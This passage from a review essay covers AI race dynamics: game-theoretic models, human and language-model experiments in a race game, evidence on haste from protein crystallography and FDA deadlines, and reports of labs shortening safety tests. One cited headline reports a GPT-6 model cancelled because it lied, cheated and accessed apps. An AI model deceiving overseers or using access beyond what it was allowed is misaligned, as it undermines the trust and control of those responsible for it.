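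In the models so far, any developer can meet and imitate any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. If every developer has four neighbours, the results barely change. If a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe practice becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone of a short race, though it does not disappear.

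The reason is probably that neighbours copy a well-connected developer, which then has to race against its imitators. At a risk of 60 percent, a developer earns 0.3 per race if it and its neighbours are all unsafe, and 0.5 if they are all safe. This difference adds up over many races, so neighbours become more likely to copy a safe leader than an unsafe one.

The effect nearly vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of connections. So inequality helps only if firms copy those with the largest total profits, rather than those that earn the most from each product.

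Regulators might need to control only a few firms. In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, when the best-connected developers in a short race are forced to be safe, unsafe practice falls sharply in the dilemma zone and more gradually at low risk, where haste is useful. In a long race, forcing one developer in a thousand to be safe is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where taking risks would have been more beneficial. The simulated populations have about a thousand developers, so the results are weak evidence about a race between a few leading laboratories.

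### When others share the harm

All these thresholds assume that setbacks are private. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that Han co-wrote, defends this assumption by arguing that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users. But in *Both eyes open*, Han and his co-authors had called it inaccurate, since a disaster could harm the public or bring a government backlash against the whole industry. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, attributes weak spending on safety to "privatized profits but socialized harms". The assumption fits product failures that drive away customers fairly well, but not a case where an AI system helps a criminal shut down a hospital, because the patients suffer most.

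*To regulate or not* includes a test of shared harm in which a safe developer also loses some or all of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. In a short race, this changes neither threshold. The test is weak because the safe developer has already lost the prize and has little else to lose, and because the risk to two unsafe developers is unchanged.

Suppose instead that a disaster at either of two unsafe developers ruins both, and that the disasters are independent. Each then keeps its gains with probability (1 − p)² instead of 1 − p. Repeating the two comparisons gives thresholds of 1 − 1/√s and 2 − √(1 + 1/s), or 18 and 71 percent at s = 1.5. Developers become slightly more careful, but the dilemma zone grows because mutual haste now leaves them worse off at much lower risks. Bova and colleagues also find that the dilemma zone is larger when companies share the risk, and that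 regulators can deter unsafe practice more easily there.

Harm to outsiders has a different effect. It does not change what developers earn, so unsafe practice still spreads up to 78 percent. But if each disaster costs outsiders h times what it costs the developer, safety is better for everyone taken together when

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

If outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer, the threshold falls from 33 to 3 percent. Customers also benefit from getting a technology sooner, and if they gain as much as the developers do, the threshold rises to 6 percent. Over-regulation is then a concern only at very low risks. At a private risk of 10 percent, where haste is preferable in the original model, the expected harm to outsiders would cancel the developers' gain from racing.

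## Experiments with people and language models

The imitation models predict a sharp change in behaviour once haste becomes dangerous enough, and experiments can test whether people playing for money behave that way. In earlier tournament experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. But risky moves in those games rarely both sped up a race and added to the danger. They do both in the experiment the two researchers published in July 2026, which uses a race adapted from *To regulate or not*.

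### The rules of the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. It lasted nine rounds on average.

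The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they differed. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A loser faced no setback and kept the points from the rounds.

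The imitation model's thresholds at this speed are 33 and 78 percent, so each of its regions contains one of the three risk levels. In the experiment, however, the race ends at a random time, so haste does not bring the prize any sooner, and mutual safety becomes the better outcome at a much lower risk than in the model. Repeating the model's two comparisons with the experiment's payoffs gives thresholds of 13 and 66 percent, and each region still contains one risk level.

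### What the models predicted and what people did

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. The table gives the expected points for players who never change their behaviour, the share of unsafe choices the model predicts at its main setting, and the share of unsafe choices people made from the second round on.

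| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts that unsafe play barely changes between 10 and 60 percent, then collapses between 60 and 90. People played slightly more safely at 60 percent than at 10, and equally safely at 60 and 90.

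Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60. The main analysis, with 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, does not support it. Judging from the reported effect size, the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more because partners influenced each other, which is still far smaller than the predicted collapse.

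The other registered prediction was that people who like risk would play unsafe more often. Participants first chose one of six coin tosses, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a gamble that paid either 2 or 70. Their choice did not predict how they raced at any risk level.

The results for the 10 percent group call for more caution. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Simple comparisons show more unsafe play in it than in the other two groups (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016), but these comparisons treat the two members of a pair as independent. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for pairing and participants' backgrounds. The groups also differed in composition because the researchers recruited them at different times. About seven in ten members of the 10 percent group were South African, compared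 with fewer than one in four in the 60 percent group.

Some unsafe play makes sense even at the highest risk. Against a rival that is always safe, a player can skip precautions only in the first round and finish half a step ahead. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, this carries about a 12 percent chance of a setback and is worth roughly 97 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. But people skipped precautions much more often than that. A winner who was unsafe in 56 percent of rounds at that risk level had about an even chance of losing everything.

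Fernández Domingos and Han can bring their model closer to the observed averages by making imitation much noisier. At the best-fitting setting, a player who compares earnings with someone 50 points ahead has a 62 percent chance of copying that person, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random. A model this noisy can reproduce mild differences between groups, but the fit is weak evidence that people followed its strategies.

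The experiment does not fully test the imitation models either. Each participant played one race against one rival and never saw how other pairs had done, so nobody could copy the players who earned the most. Experienced players might respond more strongly to the risk.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just made one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). At those odds, someone who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time. This resembles the gradual trimming of precautions that Armstrong and colleagues had suggested.

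The title of the study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, refers to a weaker result. After a round in which both players were safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (−0.296, p = 0.048). Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the effect of a lead after other kinds of round:

| Last round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step of lead |
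|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Being ahead made little difference to players who had just moved safely while their rival gained half a step, which is where a lead should matter most if fear of falling behind were the main force. Players who were ahead and had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, more inclined to make another. Even the effect of a lead after both players had moved safely is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out what each player did in the first round.

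Exploratory results carry less weight because researchers choose them after seeing the data. If position had no effect, a pattern with a p-value of 0.048 or lower would still appear about once in 21 attempts, so anyone who examines enough patterns will find a few. The response to a rival's last move has a p-value of 0.002, which makes luck a much less likely explanation.

The size of that response depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a mixed-effects regression, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), or odds about 1.3 times higher. Some pairs were reckless throughout, so a rival's unsafe move is partly a sign of a reckless pair. Neither regression isolates a cause, because every move depends on the whole race up to that point. A cleaner test would pair people with a computer opponent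 whose moves the researchers set at random.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse*, a study published in August 2026, tested seven language models in the two-player game. They were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most are small, fast models, although the study's title calls them "frontier". Each model played 30 races against itself. Fernández Domingos and Han, two of the co-authors, supplied the human data for comparison.

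The table gives the share of unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk, with the human figures counted from the second round.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

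Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time. Opus 5's choices changed sharply with risk, from nearly all unsafe at 10 percent risk to nearly all safe at 90 percent. At those two levels, its choices were closer to the four-strategy model's prediction than people's were.

Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe at every risk level, whereas most of the models stayed within a narrow band. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of all races into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because sixty records of one model are closer to one person playing sixty times than to sixty different people, and nobody knows how varied a single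 person's games would be.

A model can also match the human average for different reasons. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 54 percent of the time over the first five rounds, close to the human 56 percent. But in a statistical analysis of what predicted the next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, though it played far more safely.

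Instructions affected the models' play much more than the danger built into the game did. The researchers told some models that the executive they were playing had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk attitude had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). If a company let such a model decide when to skip a test, the wording of the model's instructions could affect the decision more than the risk itself.

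It is unclear how well the models understood the race. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without calculating their expected payoff. The results for the seven models show how they behave under particular prompts, but provide little evidence of whether they weighed speed against danger.

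The study also included races with three, four and five companies, but only for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe choices was 16 percent with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's was 84, 87 and 84 percent. The imitation model predicts that unsafe practice spreads more easily as companies join, and these figures show no steady rise. But they are a poor test of that prediction, because each model ran only ten races at each risk level and group size, and the payoffs per round and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of companies.

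These larger races show why the effect of a player's position is hard to interpret. Without any description of its executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which looks like a reaction to being behind. When the researchers described the executive as bold, the pattern reversed, with 50 percent unsafe play when last and 63 percent when leading. This is probably because unsafe moves are faster, so players that have been reckless all along are more likely to be in the lead. The same selection effect may explain why people who were ahead after an unsafe move tended to make another.

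### Role-play exercises

In role-play, researchers give up control over the rules so that participants can negotiate, bluff and change their plans. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which facilitators ran over four years. Participants sit around a table with cards and dice and play as the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI.

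Races in these games tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cyberattacks or unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project supports a widespread fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

The evidence consists of the facilitators' observations of a game about a race. Players given rival roles and a technology to win will probably compete, so it is not surprising that these players did. It is more informative that they also negotiated, which participants in the online experiment could not do. To measure how an agreement affects safety, the facilitators would have to run otherwise identical games with and without one.

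The think tank RAND has run similar exercises with officials. Girven reported in October 2025 that his team there had run 52 two-hour sessions based on nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers and industry leaders among the players. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 senior government officials, analysts and other experts dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, ran another scenario four times, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a robot insurgency. In both scenarios something has already gone wrong, so they are better for studying how a government reacts to a failure than how long it would have tested beforehand.

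### From players to laboratories and ministries

Players in the online experiment received a fixed £2 and could win a prize of 100 points, worth another £2. People may gamble more freely with such sums than a company would with its future. But the players bore the whole loss from a setback themselves, while a laboratory or a defence ministry can put outsiders at risk, which may make it less cautious than the players were. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so the 56 percent of unsafe choices is not an estimate of how often real developers would cut tests.

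The participants were online workers with an average age of 28, who decided alone and had two minutes for each choice. In a company or ministry, lawyers, engineers and superiors can object to a shortcut or demand one. The tendency to match a rival's last move might persist there, since managers and ministers also watch competitors. But the participants saw every unsafe move as soon as it happened, whereas a laboratory rarely knows which tests its rival has skipped and may respond to a rumour or a release date instead.

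The fixed rules also leave out the main purpose of testing, to find out whether a system is dangerous. Players knew the setback risk exactly and learned nothing new from a safe move. An experiment closer to real testing would give each player a product with a possible hidden fault and let them use rounds to look for it. Researchers could then see whether a rival's progress makes people stop looking too early, and whether they still stop early when a failure would also cost the other player money.

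The experiment also does not show that competition causes unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe moves paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen them even without a race. Adding a comparison group that played under the same rules but split the prize equally, regardless of who was ahead, would show how much of the unsafe play comes from the contest.

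## Measured effects of haste in science and drug approval

Experimenters can choose how dangerous haste is in a game, but they cannot make the players' careers depend on the result. Real AI companies that face more competition also differ in size, money and technology, so any difference in their testing may have other causes. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the same difficulty has long limited the usefulness of models of innovation races. Better comparisons exist in structural biology, where scientists race to publish, and in US drug regulation, where officials work against a deadline.

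### Racing to publish protein structures

To work out a protein's folded shape, structural biologists grow a crystal of it, expose the crystal to X-rays and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. They can nearly always improve the crystal or the model by spending longer on it, but another team may publish first. Teams that come second still get some credit, but Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that their projects are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21 percent fewer citations.

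In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model how valuable projects attract more teams, which gives each team more reason to publish early. The most important proteins should therefore get the poorest work. They test this on 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein, in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require scientists to deposit their results.

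Hill and Stein measure a project's potential by predicting how often other papers will cite it in its first three years. They use only facts a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the organism the protein comes from and how many papers had already discussed it. The predictions are rough and explain about 18 percent of the variation in citations. A project counts as a race if a second team had already deposited a near-identical protein when the first team's structure came out. Completion time runs from the X-ray session to the deposit, so it excludes the time spent growing the crystal.

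Quality is an index of three scores, which measure the detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data that the scientist had set aside, and the share of implausible angles in the molecule's backbone. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, which prevents authors from inflating them.

Hill and Stein compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. In university and company laboratories, the high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, compared with a base of about 6 percent. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

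A preference for famous proteins among careless scientists could explain only part of the gap. Among projects led by the same scientist, quality still falls by about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in time is no longer statistically significant. Important proteins might also be harder to solve, but allowing for molecular size, which strongly predicts quality, reduces the gap by only about a tenth.

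### Scientists with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to map a wide range of proteins, provide a stronger check. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. In these groups, quality falls by about 0.26 standard deviations between low-potential and high-potential proteins, compared with 0.65 elsewhere. If quality fell only because important proteins are harder to map, the decline should be just as steep in both. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 to competition, and consider it a conservative estimate because the genomics groups may feel some competition too.

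This reasoning assumes that important proteins are harder by the same amount for both kinds of laboratory. The genomics groups choose their own targets and on average solve smaller, simpler proteins. If they avoid the hardest important proteins, the estimate is too high.

The genomics groups were also much faster, averaging 0.6 years compared with 1.7, partly because they often skip writing a paper. Fast work can therefore still be good, and the damage from haste depends on which steps people skip to save time.

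The direct comparison between races and other projects is less convincing. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner, but their structures were not measurably worse (0.018 standard deviations lower in quality, with a standard error of 0.028). Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that actual races are a noisy measure of this fear. They therefore compare human proteins with others, because human proteins attract more medical interest and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. By this method, this extra competition shortens a project by two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

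Noise cannot be the whole explanation, however. It should shrink the effects on time and quality by the same proportion, but switching to the human-protein method makes the effect on time about 12 times larger and the effect on quality almost 400 times larger. One possible reason is that two teams are more likely to finish the same protein when it is easy, which would hide a loss of quality in the direct comparison. Human proteins may also be harder to study in ways their size does not reveal, which would exaggerate the loss in the human-protein method.

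Hill and Stein avoided this problem in a survey experiment by choosing at random what each scientist read. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who read that a rival was very probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they probably had no rival. The group with the likely rival also scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of six quality checks, and 5 to 10 percent lower on the more substantial ones, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists in most other fields answered similarly in a wider survey with 8,237 responses.

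This is the cleanest evidence that a rival causes haste, though only about one in ten of the structural biologists replied, and they described what they would do rather than what they had done. The planned time fell by a third while the checks fell by only a few percent, so most of the saving would presumably come from other changes, such as working longer hours or putting other projects aside.

### The cost of repairing rushed work

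The loss of quality is large enough to matter to users. Designing a drug to fit a protein generally requires X-ray detail of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35 percent of the first structures from university and company laboratories are less detailed than that.

Later teams recover about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but on average the best version appears 4.1 years after the first. These teams usually have to grow a new crystal and start again. Hill and Stein estimate that this duplicated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about that cost widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

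The upper figures include every repeated structure, whether or not it was an improvement. Even the lower figures attribute all the improved repeats to racing, although better equipment would have led scientists to redo some careful work too. The estimate also leaves out what other researchers gained by having a usable structure sooner. Hill and Stein do not conclude that science needs less competition, since the hope of being first also makes people work harder.

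Structural biologists once avoided such races by custom. When a scientist announced that they had crystallised a protein, others usually left it alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Scientists now keep their projects secret, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding whether a company could sell a new drug. Under a law passed that year, companies pay fees that pay for more reviewers, and the agency aims to decide on nine in ten applications within a set time. The limit is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance in treatment. For most others, it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in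 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The agency has no rival that might approve the drug first, so its deadlines can show how time pressure affects testing and review, but not whether competition creates that pressure.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce their numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Carpenter then admitted some mistakes but stood by his conclusion, and said the FDA's records also contained errors (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between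 FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15 percent later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. The odds of a problem were about 3.4 times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, so reclassifying a few would change the result considerably. Only 28 percent of the drugs in these data were approved near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides counted approvals differently.

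Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that the deadlines changed when the agency acted. With the deadlines in place, the approval rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines. When the limit for other drugs moved from twelve months to ten, their peak moved with it.

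They then compared the later records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, the company's experience and the year of application. The table shows how much more common each problem was among drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

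| Later problem | Ratio to other drugs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New severe warning on the label (odds) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons (odds) | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Some dosage forms discontinued (odds) | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Safety alerts (number, drugs approved since 1996) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |

The deadline falls a fixed time after the application, whatever the drug's merits, which makes it useful for studying the effects of time pressure. But the drugs approved just before it are not a random sample. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug that raises doubts may take all the time available, and it might have caused more trouble later even without a deadline. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar time before 1992, and still found more problems among the deadline drugs. That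 comparison also has a weakness, because doctors and regulators have become better at detecting side effects since then.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from rushing the last steps of a review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise drug labels, which tell doctors about risks and who should not take the drug. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. But among those drugs, the link between last-minute approval and skipping this step was significant in only one of two analyses. If labels are the main problem, some of the later warnings may reflect poor instructions for drugs the agency was right to approve.

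Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contains several clear errors and omits obvious factors that could affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it is. After they correct the data and add such factors, the relationship between approval timing and drug safety is neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side is neutral, since Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's reply in 2008 and Carpenter was defending his earlier finding. There were so few withdrawals that a few errors could create a false effect, but a real effect could also easily fail to reach significance. The drug studies are good evidence that deadlines cause decisions to cluster, but much weaker evidence that this makes the approved drugs more dangerous.

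Even if it does, the deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner, as Carpenter and colleagues accept.

### How far the results apply to AI

Hill and Stein expect similar effects in fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second is a serious disadvantage, and more time reliably improves the work. AI developers probably meet the first two conditions. The third holds for tests such as Kaur's, in which more prompts rule out rarer faults, but not for finding faults that nobody yet knows how to look for. Where all three hold, the most valuable AI systems would attract the most competitors and get the most hurried testing, even though their faults could do the most damage.

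The FDA's experience is closer to that of a government office with a fixed period to examine a model, such as the 30 days in the American order of June 2026. Officials there might leave the hardest questions to the last few days and then rush them. The comparison is limited because the order does not require the government to approve a model before release.

The size of these effects is much harder to extrapolate to AI. A poor protein structure mainly harms researchers who rely on it, and another team can replace it. A regulator can protect future patients by withdrawing a drug, though those already harmed may not recover. An AI failure could injure people who never used the system, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it. A drop in quality would also be harder to notice in AI, which has no equivalent of the protein archive's objective scores.

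Both studies also measure fairly common failures. We can learn little from the rate of new drug warnings about how haste affects the chance of a disaster that has never happened. AI developers might take more care than crystallographers if they thought a mistake would be irreversible.

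## What frontier AI companies have done about testing

Outsiders can rarely tell how much care AI developers take, because the companies seldom publish how long they tested a model or which tests they dropped. The public record consists of release dates, company policies and safety reports, leaks to journalists, and the accounts of people who resigned. Outsiders can often tell from this record that a company hurried or held back, but finding out why is much harder.

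### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The most detailed report of a testing shortcut is an April 2025 Financial Times article by Cristina Criddle, which *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces. Citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, Criddle reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a model built for complex reasoning. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures" from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

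A GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week of similar work on o3 would have missed anything that took as long to find. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations. This is plausible for Kaur's tests for rare faults, since a computer can run thousands of prompts quickly, but less convincing for faults that people find only after weeks of trying different approaches.

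Automation also doesn't explain two other complaints in the article. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, such as one trained further on virology, to see whether it could help someone make a virus more transmissible. Criddle reported that the company had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for the newer o3-mini gives such a result only for GPT-4o. These tests need outside experts, special data and computing power, so OpenAI may have skipped them to save money as well as time. The company said there was no agreed recipe for such tests and its own methods were the best available.

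The other complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model and then kept improving it before release. OpenAI called the tested versions "basically identical" to the final ones. If so, the test results should still mostly apply to the released version, but an outsider would need access to both versions to check.

Several outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), for example, attributed it to the Financial Times. METR, the outside testing organisation, did provide evidence that at least one outside test was short. It disclosed that it had little time with o3 before release, and less than with the earlier model o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. The claim about OpenAI's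 motive comes from anonymous sources.

### Release dates and late safety reports

Frequent releases are weaker evidence of haste than they seem, because a company can test several models at the same time. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. If Google kept up that rate and tested each model for twelve weeks, it would have about seven models in testing at any moment, which a company of its size could probably manage. The releases also differed in who could use them. Only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked it first.

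OpenAI was releasing models quickly too. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned another for October. Judging the testing would require knowing when the tests on each model began and how many people worked on them.

Developers usually describe their tests in a safety report, often called a system card or model card, and sometimes publish it after customers have the product. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI also released deep research, a tool that browses the web to answer research questions, to subscribers on its Pro plan before publishing the tool's safety report.

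A company can test a product before launch and still publish its report on those tests afterward. OpenAI says it tested deep research before the first launch, then did more automated testing and human probing before offering it more widely. But a late report means outside experts cannot point out a missing test until the first customers are already using the product.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

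Company policies are better evidence of motive, since some mention competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards a model then needs. The company revised the framework in April 2025, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

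The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

This last condition matters most in a race. If every company had the same clause and judged its rivals correctly, none could undercut another, so the gradual trimming of precautions that Armstrong and colleagues describe could not start. But if two companies each underestimated the other's safeguards, both could lower their own. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more dangerous, because a company's own precautions matter less when a disaster is likely anyway.

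Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, from February 2026, drops that unilateral commitment and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

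Anthropic's change is the clearest case of a company citing competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. But neither policy is evidence that the company that wrote it shortened a particular test. Anthropic's change may also have a benefit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives outsiders false assurance.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his view that the safety work is real but inadequate given the pressure on it. He argues that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

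Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, though he thought the company was trying its best. He was speaking for himself, and the 10 percent is a judgement with no calculation behind it. Still, his reply shows that Anthropic's decision to continue can't be explained by everyone there thinking the danger is negligible.

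David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has resigned (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He also objected to the company's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

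Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of his essay, notes that the problems he describes are those of Silicon Valley in general. Software companies learned to release early and fix bugs later because most bugs are cheap to fix. If that habit is the main cause of the problems, OpenAI might test too little even without a close rival.

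OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices and slows down when needed. Both men knew the work firsthand, Robinson especially. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, because colleagues who think the testing is adequate have less reason to write an essay about it.

### Releases that companies held back

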